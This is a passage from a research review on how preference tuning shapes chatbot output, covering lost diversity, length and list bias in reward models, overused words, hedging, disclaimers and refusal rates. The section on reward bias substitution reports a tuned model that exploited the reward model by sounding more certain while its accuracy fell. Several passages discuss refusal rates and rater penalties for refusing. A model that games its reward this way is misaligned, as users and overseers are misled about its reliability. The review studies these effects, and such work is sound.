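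A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which action fits, or it may recognize the right action and still not comply. In most of the failures, the model also failed the recognition test. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the final Llama models, whose steering and recognition scores were both near zero, on correctly answered recognition questions for both sides. After a few updates, both scores exceeded 90% on held-out questions, and the models largely kept their trained default.

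Such a quick repair suggests that the one-sided training had hidden the knowledge more than erased it. A model that didn't know the answers and guessed at random would be right for both sides on about a quarter of the questions. These models scored near zero, so they were probably picking the trained side whatever the prompt asked. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. They also note that the two kinds of prompt are so similar that training on one could directly improve performance on the other.

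Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, and they say it isn't meant to represent deployed models. Ordinary preference tuning has many aims, usually including following the user's instructions, which should help preserve steerability. The experiment is good evidence that strong pressure toward one view can make other views hard to obtain on request, but it doesn't show how far this has happened in current chatbots. The success of lists and rewordings suggests that much of their variety in creative writing has survived.

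### Changing how the software picks words

Developers can also try to restore variety without relying on the user's prompt. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works poorly. In the 14 models examined, a few good tokens had most of the probability, and a long tail mixed good and bad tokens. A higher temperature moves much of the probability to the bad ones. Cutoffs such as top-p either exclude good tokens or let bad ones in, and the losses accumulate over an answer. If a strict cutoff kept 90% of the good tokens at each of 20 points, only about 12% of the good answers would remain reachable.

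*Conformative decoding*, from Peeperkorn and colleagues, uses the base model to adjust the probabilities of the tuned model's candidate tokens. At each step, it keeps the tuned model's most likely tokens, up to 95% of the probability, and averages the two models' log probabilities for them. If the tuned model splits 90 to 10 between two tokens and the base model splits evenly, the result is 75 to 25. Tokens outside the tuned model's top 95% are excluded, even if they are likely under the base model.

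In the story test, the method modestly increased diversity for four of the five models, but Llama 3.1 8B's stories became less varied in wording. Precision, the share of a model's stories that fall within the range of human ones, stayed the same or rose slightly, so there was no measured loss of quality, though the test did not include human ratings. The method requires access to the base model and has to run two models at once.

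### Changing the training

Other remedies change the training objective. Slocum and colleagues give the KL penalty's two effects, on variety and on plausibility, separate weights. If w is the weight on variety (measured as entropy), the objective and its exact solution are:

expected reward + w × entropy + β × average log(old probability)

new probability ∝ old probability^(β/w) × exp(reward / w)

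When w equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. In the example of the warm and funny birthday messages, the warm one reached 88% with β at 0.1, and raising w alone to 0.4 reduces its share to 62%. This can also lower quality because the exponent β/w is now a quarter, so an answer that was 1,000 times less likely than another with the same reward becomes only about six times less likely. Poor answers that the reward model doesn't penalize can therefore return along with the good ones.

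Dierking and colleagues propose a more selective change. They add a penalty when the mix of perspectives in the model's answers departs from a mix the developer has chosen. In theory, this changes only how often each perspective appears, and leaves the relative probabilities of answers within a perspective as RLHF would set them. For example, if ordinary RLHF would produce a 99 to 1 split and the developer wants an even one, giving the new penalty the same weight as the KL penalty results in a split of about 91 to 9. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, a practical version moved the mix on one value dimension closer to its target, while training still raised the reward on a different dimension.

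A third option is to keep the DPO objective and change the preference pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model writes many answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO typically pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual answer from a high-scoring group with the most typical answer from a low-scoring group. By setting how wide these groups are, the developer chooses how much reward to trade for variety.

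In the main test, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At one setting, the DivPO model's lists were 74.6% more diverse than the ordinary DPO model's, but their reward scores were 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", "witness" appeared 11 times in 16 lists from the DPO model. The DivPO model's lists for that title had the same average score as the DPO model's, and no word appeared in them more than five times.

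The gain was smaller for whole stories. At the same setting, the number of different words rose by 15% compared with ordinary DPO, and the reward fell by 2%. At the widest setting, the figures were 30% and 7%. The original Llama model wrote all of these stories from the other models' keywords, so the test doesn't show how a model trained with DivPO would write a story itself. Lanchantin and colleagues also used the same reward model to choose the training pairs and to judge quality, and people might judge the loss of quality differently.

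Springer and colleagues address the variety lost during SFT, before preference tuning begins. They pretrain a model on documents with tags for features such as topic and location. During SFT, the model sees tags but isn't trained to predict them, so it still chooses them much as it learned to in pretraining. When it answers, it first generates tags and then writes text to fit them. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of ordinary SFT at every size tested. The gains were much smaller when pretraining had not included tags, so developers can't get the full benefit by adding the method to a model pretrained without them.

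The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains the model to vary its answers when given a role number, while leaving its default answers largely unchanged. During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, with instructions as plain as "You are role 3". It earns a reward for making each answer differ from the most similar answer under another role, but only if the answer passes a quality threshold based on the original model's scores. Without a role number, the model gives a single answer in the usual way.

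In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades with roles switched on, compared with 18 from the original Qwen3-8B. On open-ended tasks, its answers were 76% more diverse in meaning than those of the best DivPO version. Its accuracy on general benchmarks was 7 percentage points higher than that version's and about 10 points higher than the original model's. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so a model could do well on them even if the fortieth shade of blue it named, or the sixth birthday message it wrote, was worse than the first.

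## Length, formatting and stock wording

An answer from a preference-tuned model may run long, break into bullet points or contain phrases that readers associate with chatbots. These habits carry over from one request to the next, so a recipe and an explanation of black holes can look alike.

*Verbosity* is length that adds nothing the user needs. Thoroughness makes an answer longer too, but with useful content. Here are three made-up answers to "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?":

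- Short: "About a week."
- Thorough: "About a week, peeled or unpeeled. Put them in the fridge within two hours of cooking."
- Verbose: "Great question! Hard-boiled eggs are a convenient and nutritious snack, and storing them properly is key to keeping them fresh. In general, you can expect them to keep in the refrigerator for about a week. With a little planning, you can enjoy them all week long!"

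The verbose answer uses 46 words to give the same information as the three-word one, while the thorough answer adds a safety rule that someone with a bowl of warm eggs may need. Word counts don't distinguish padding from useful detail, so a study of length also has to check whether the extra words help.

### From preference data to longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked length bias through each step of RLHF, using Llama 7B and three preference datasets: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations (RLCD).

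In all three datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one slightly more often than not. The reward models learned a much stronger link between length and quality, and RLHF then made the answers longer:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
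| Share of reward gain that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and measured how much RLHF raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. That estimate is rough because few answers from before RLHF were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length explained all but 15% of the gain.

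The last row shows the result of replacing the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close its length was to a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Training with this formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also have favored long answers.

Length alone doesn't explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula wrote only 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%. Training for length therefore seems to have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely have written, and so pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate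 fell to 53%.

They also tried to remove the bias by balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Most of what the reward model had learned from that dataset was apparently to score longer answers higher.

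### Length-controlled evaluation

If judges favor long answers, a model can rise in the rankings just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2024 to remove this advantage. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the request is, and how much the two answers differ in length. It then recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

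Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the regression attributes 0.3 of that 0.405 to longer answers, 0.105 remains, and the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

The adjustment treats useful and useless length alike. If the thorough egg answer beats the short one because it includes a safety rule, the regression may count part of that deserved win as length bias. The method is better for checking whether a model gained its rank by padding its answers than for finding the right length for an answer.

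Current chatbots write a lot. The median reply in the ThoughtTrace conversations has 561 tokens. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), four models available in April 2026 wrote stories averaging about 640 words in response to prompts as bare as "Write a story". These figures come from finished models, so they don't show how much of the length is due to preference tuning. They also don't show how much of it readers would call padding.

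### What newer reward models favor

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of people with those of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges. For each feature, such as length or list formatting, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of that feature. They then had the rewritten answer revised to remove the feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair.

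The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of pairs on lists, but in more than half on jargon, which is worse than chance. They did about as badly on vague answers. For the chat models acting as judges, length was one of the two features on which their preferences differed most from people's.

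The length result is somewhat hard to interpret because the longer answers weren't always pure padding. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The long one is wordy, but it also suggests jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day, so a reader could reasonably prefer it.

People evidently like lists, at least for the short questions in this test. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model reproduced this split exactly and the language model started out using lists half the time, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β at 0.1 would raise the share of lists to 99.8%. Tuning can therefore produce far too many lists even when the reward model accurately reflects people's preferences.

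In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length could outweigh correctness. For grade-school maths problems, they collected correct answers averaging 171 words, wrong answers averaging 184 words, and padded correct answers averaging 477 words. A sound reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

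All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Developers had trained these models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Maths is convenient for this test because it is easy to lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct, but the same models might treat padding differently in advice or an email.

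Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining the reward model. They found a direction in its internal activations that separated padded answers from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. The method worked less well for another bias they discovered, in which the score depends on how closely an answer's style resembles that of particular language models.

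### When developers penalize length

Developers can also subtract points for length during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this on a three-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using a recent reward model. They trained the chat model with no penalty, with a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, and with a penalty of 8, running each version four times.

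With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

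Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. A reward model may give higher scores for several superficial features, and when developers penalize one, training can exploit another. Here, the model apparently gained reward by sounding more certain. The experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell. Shorter answers might have left out reasoning that helped the model get the facts right. The experiment also covered only one small model and one reward model.

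The usual checks can miss such side effects because they score a fixed set of answers, while training leads the model to write different ones. Pooling answers to many requests can also hide a bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that had reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on average across five reward models. Among answers to the same request, however, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. Preference tuning depends on these comparisons within a request. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

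Written guidance can also influence style, but in October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Outsiders therefore have fewer written rules to check a model's style against.

### Few tokens change, mostly early ones

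In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which words tuning changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token.

The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the "1" that begins a numbered list. Words that carried facts were usually the base model's first choice too. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. An opening such as "Here are some" leads both models to write a list, so a few early tokens can determine the form of the rest of the answer.

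These results are compatible with the large losses of diversity found elsewhere, because the test uses a token's rank and ignores its probability. If a base model would compare time to a river 30% of the time and a tuned model 98% of the time, "river" could be the top-ranked token for both, and the test would show no change. The base model's rankings are also more likely to match the chat model's because the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote.

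The shifts don't require preference tuning either. Lin and colleagues tested three pairs of base and tuned models, and two of the tuned models had only undergone SFT. In all three pairs, 5 to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and many of the affected words were the same across the pairs.

Tuning makes a model's writing much easier to recognize as AI-written. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models continue the same openings of essays, news articles, stories and other human-written texts. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Length can't explain the difference, because the researchers kept only continuations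 within 20% of the original's length. The comparison covers all the training after the base model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why language models use words such as "delve" and "underscore" far more often than people do. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the chat version 51 times; for "underscore", the rates were 4 and 125. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of these were also more frequent in its continuations than in the original human abstracts.

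Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people to find out whether raters might be responsible for the overused words. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, 90% of the participants were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia. They chose between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After exclusions for inattention, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favored the abstract with more of these words.

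That preference is tiny, but it could have a large effect. In the exact solution, a model that started with even odds would write the word-heavy version 72% of the time with β at 0.1 and almost always with β at 0.01.

The results for "nuanced" don't fit this account so well. The word had the largest increase of any, yet participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found signs of a similar reaction to "delve". Raters who worked before these words became notorious may have reacted differently.

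The chat version also went through SFT, so its differences from the base version may not all come from preference tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that SFT isn't known to cause overuse, but a model that imitates examples full of "underscore" would presumably pick up the word. Their experiment shows that raters could have encouraged such vocabulary, but not how much of it was already there before preference tuning.

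The problem extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news text with human writing. In the Spanish sample, for example, the model used *imborrable* ("indelible") 68 times and people never used it. A verb meaning "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to a summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026).

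### "Not X, but Y"

Some overused patterns are whole constructions. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". This construction is useful for correcting a mistaken idea. If someone says that a faster processor didn't help their slow computer, it makes sense to reply that the bottleneck is the disk and not the processor. If nobody has mentioned the processor, there is no mistaken idea to correct.

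Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as the human texts. Of the models' 307 uses, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with a third of the 33 human uses. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, which were then audited, and the human sample is small. The people were also answering different prompts from the models.

The experiments with reward models are stronger evidence about the cause. Peng and colleagues reversed the order of the construction to "Y, not X", which keeps the content but loses the stock phrasing. Where the correction was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77% of the pairs that weren't tied. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. The first three also favored the original order in pairs that a separate judge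 had rated equal in quality.

Peng and colleagues also tracked the construction through the training stages of open-weight models. Both SFT and preference optimization tended to make it more frequent, so reward models can strengthen a pattern that SFT has already made more common.

### Two generations of grammar

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the grammar of older base models with that of newer tuned ones. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, given the headline and the first three words. A detailed computer grammar of English identified the sentence constructions and the *lexical types*, fine-grained classes of words such as verbs that take a noun phrase as their object.

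Human writers used the most varied constructions, followed by the older models and then the newer ones. The older models used a wider variety of lexical types than people did, and the newer models used less variety than the older ones. The newer models used fewer names, dates and other specifics, and GPT-4o in particular seldom quoted anyone. Human news writing hardly changed between the two periods.

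Sentence length changed a great deal:

| | Average sentence (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human writers | 22 | 32 to 33% |
| Older base models | 18 to 19 | 35 to 39% |
| Newer tuned models | 26 to 30 | 1 to 4% |

Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The base models continued the text, but the newer models were told to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of about two or three sentences, which could lead them to pack more into each sentence. The two groups also differ in size, training data and developer. The study shows that the newer models' news writing is more uniform, but not that preference tuning, or even tuning in general, caused the change.

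### Elias and the lighthouse

Stock wording is clearest in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of the request "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, the word "keeper" in 48.1%, and a character named Elias in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. At least one of a set of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

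One of the four models was OLMo 3, whose training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining data. They were more common in the stories used for later training, but still far from dominant:

| Training data | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 (3.0%) |
| DPO, preferred answers only | 6,876 | 548 (8.0%) |
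| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 (10.9%) |

SFT supplied about 70% of the stories with these words, but such stories made up a larger share of the data at the later stages. The counts therefore don't show whether SFT or preference tuning caused the habit. DPO would directly favor the words only if they were more common in preferred stories than in rejected ones, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. Running the same five prompts on OLMo 3's checkpoints after each stage would show when lighthouses begin to dominate.

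Hamilton and Mimno guess that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and leaves generic tales as the safe choice. There may also be a simpler reason why less than 4% of the training stories could have so much influence. Many training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, whom people presumably asked for by name. For a bare "Write a story", the model may draw mainly on examples with similarly open requests, and lighthouses could be much more common in those than in training stories in general.

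*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured the repetition of names on a larger scale, in 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Real-life popularity doesn't explain this. Leo was the most common name both in the French stories and in French birth records, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

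Telling a model to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Forbidding its 20 most frequent names cut the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but models began repeating other names. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The ban also made names less realistic. In English, the share that appeared in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues got better results by separating the naming from the writing. The model first writes the story with placeholders, then proposes several sets of names by verbalized sampling. A program counts the names already used and rejects any that have become too frequent. This reduced matches by 95% and kept the share of real names much closer to normal, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. Placeholders and lists of names without the program's count reduced matches by 89%. Most of the repetition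 therefore comes from how models choose names by default, since they can supply many others when asked.

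## Hedging, disclaimers and vagueness

A common complaint about preference tuning is that it makes chatbots hedge. In the strict sense, *hedging* is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". People also use the word for four other things. Here are made-up answers of each kind to the question "Does vitamin C help a cold?":

| Form | Example | When it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
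| Expressed uncertainty | "Probably not, if you only start taking it once you're ill." | The evidence is weak, and the user can see which claim is doubtful |
| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice." | The user might mistake the answer for a professional's judgment |
| Vagueness | "Vitamin C supports your health in many ways." | The model has no reliable details and would otherwise invent some |
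| Neutrality | "Some people swear by it, and others see no difference." | Well-informed people disagree |
| Refusal | "I can't give advice about treating illnesses." | Any answer could do serious harm |

Only the first answer is much use here. Trials suggest that taking vitamin C every day shortens colds slightly, but that starting after a cold begins makes little difference, so the neutral answer leaves out what researchers know. Advice to see a doctor differs from all five because it recommends an action. It may be the most useful part of an answer to "Is this mole cancer?"

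### Expressed uncertainty

Early evidence suggested that RLHF makes models hedge less in the strict sense. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave language models multiple-choice questions and asked how certain they were of each answer. The base models used uncertain wording ("I'm not sure") more often than confident wording ("I'm certain"), as did text-davinci-002, an SFT-only model that janus had mistaken for a product of RLHF. The RLHF models used confident wording more often. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and because the prompts asked about certainty, the results don't show how often the models hedged by default.

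Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model on questions about capital cities. Each answer was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of comparisons. The same early reward model did no better than chance on answers of similar length in Fein and colleagues' maths test.

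The pattern was much weaker in the preference data used to train the reward model. Uncertain wording appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and confident wording in 2.72% and 2.95%. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose uncertain answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They also chose plain answers 9% more often than confident ones, so they did not favor added certainty.

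Some of that dislike may have been for the content of the answers, since an answer that begins "I'm not sure" is often worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) controlled for this by adding confident or uncertain wording to answers without changing their content. Llama 3 8B, judging with the reference answer provided, accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, 90.1% with confident wording and only 47.8% with uncertain wording. The wording affected the 70-billion-parameter version much less, with rates of 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. Human judges went by correctness and ignored the wording, but their task was to mark answers right or wrong, so they might still have found the uncertain ones less pleasant to read.

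Newer reward models have the same bias. In tests by Fein and colleagues, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers put that phrase before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Unlike some of the other biases, this one was fairly easy to reduce. The method the researchers had used against length bias made the models prefer direct wording on questions they could answer and uncertain wording on questions they got wrong.

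*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for such biases without specifying them in advance. Its method finds recurring differences between paired answers, has a language model describe each one, and estimates how it relates to raters' choices while holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. That feature combines two of the five forms, so the figure for uncertainty alone could be smaller.

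*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best before-and-after evidence. It compared SFT models with versions further trained by PPO or DPO, asking each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The SFT models' ratings varied widely, while the preference-tuned models' ratings were mostly high. The researchers also attached high and low ratings to identical answers, and reward models consistently gave higher scores to the versions with high ratings, whether the answer was good or bad.

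To test whether this preference caused the overconfidence, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favor high confidence ratings on good answers and low ones on bad answers. Language models tuned with it had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than those tuned with the original reward model. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school maths, the gap shrank by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73. The overconfidence depends on what the reward model favors, so preference tuning doesn't have to produce it. Ordinary tuning also left stated confidence unchanged in a more recent experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, where confidence rose only when the researchers penalized length.

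Some preference data now reward hedging where it is warranted. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes honesty among the ratings it asks model judges to give, based on whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. A judge that followed these instructions would penalize a confident mistake more than a mistake with a precise warning attached. The instructions alone don't show whether the tuned models hedge in the right places.

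### Vagueness

The case that preference tuning could make answers vaguer is stronger. Bharadwaj and colleagues define vagueness as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. In one of their examples, about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining how exercise affects them.

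The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, and chose the vague version far more often than people did. Chat models acting as judges also tended to prefer vague answers. The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer was deliberately vague. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points, the largest improvement among the five biases they studied, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

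However, the researchers tested vagueness with scientific questions rather than everyday ones, because vagueness is clearly a fault in scientific answers. People wrote 78 of the 100 queries, all about research on language processing, and the other 22 were generated to cover similar ground. A reward model that can't tell a precise answer about parsing algorithms from a vague one might do better with everyday requests, such as those for recipes. The study also didn't measure whether tuning against these reward models makes a language model vaguer. Gude and colleagues found that newer tuned models put fewer names and dates in news articles, which suggests that tuning may have this effect, but those models differed from the older ones in much more than tuning.

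Models can also be specific with one person and vague with another. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases in the voice of a clinician, a relative or the patient. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients.

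The models had the information, because they recommended the drug to patients in 79% of answers when the question was about medication. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the clinician's version used medical terms and named the diagnosis, while the patient's was a casual, misspelled description of symptoms. Preference tuning could have taught the models to be less specific with patients, but the study can't show this because it covers only finished models.

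### Disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in some tests. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted an answer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Suggesting a visit to the doctor did not count. The average rates by year of release were:

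| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The averages make the decline look smoother than it is. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and much of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers 57.2% of the time. For questions about medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But the separate rates they give for the four 2025 models average about 10%, so the published average may have a misplaced decimal point. The 10% is mostly due to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays.

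The larger and newer study by Flathers and colleagues found disclaimers in 11% of 35,055 answers, with no clear pattern across developers or generations. Twenty-one of the 41 models used them in under 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus used them in 91%. But the rate fell within some product lines. In answers to patients, it went from 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 51% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

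The rates also depend heavily on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions, but in 12% of its answers to patients in the newer study. The two studies' averages are therefore not comparable.

Chatbots still often advise users to see a professional. The model that labeled the answers collected by Flathers and colleagues found this advice in 85% of them. In a sample that people also coded, the model found it in 85% of answers and the human coders in 74%. Patients and relatives got this advice 95% of the time and clinicians 66%. Users who complain that chatbots keep sending people to the doctor can therefore be right, even if the formal disclaimer is gone.

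These findings don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Sharma and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell which design changes caused the decline in disclaimers. Developers could have removed them through new example answers, new instructions to raters or new reward models, and any of these would produce the same figures.

### Neutrality and refusal

Lake and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 gave more two-sided answers to controversial questions than the base version did. This is still the main before-and-after evidence on neutrality, but the change could be due to SFT, RLHF or both.

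The preference data suggest that raters could have encouraged this, but only up to a point. Movva and colleagues estimated these changes in win rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
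| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |

Raters in PRISM, who often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, liked balance but disliked evasion. Reddit users, who mostly wanted advice, preferred a firm answer. In Community Alignment, saying "it depends" made almost no difference to raters' preferences. A model tuned on a mixture of these datasets would get conflicting signals about neutrality, and how neutral it became would depend on the proportions.

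The signals conflict even more sharply on refusal. LMArena's users penalized refusals heavily, often preferring toxic content, while HH-RLHF's raters penalized answers that went along with dangerous requests. Tuning could therefore make refusals more or less common, depending on the data and on whether the requests are harmless. Users also care how a model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining occasional refusals made users more satisfied with them.

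Preference tuning has tended to reduce expressed uncertainty, so the complaint about hedging is mostly wrong on that point. It is probably right about two-sided answers on controversial questions, though SFT may be partly responsible. None of these studies measured disclaimers, vagueness or refusals on everyday requests immediately before and after preference tuning.

### Why fewer uncertain words need not mean better calibration

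A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. Counting hedges can't test this, because the count doesn't show whether the model hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

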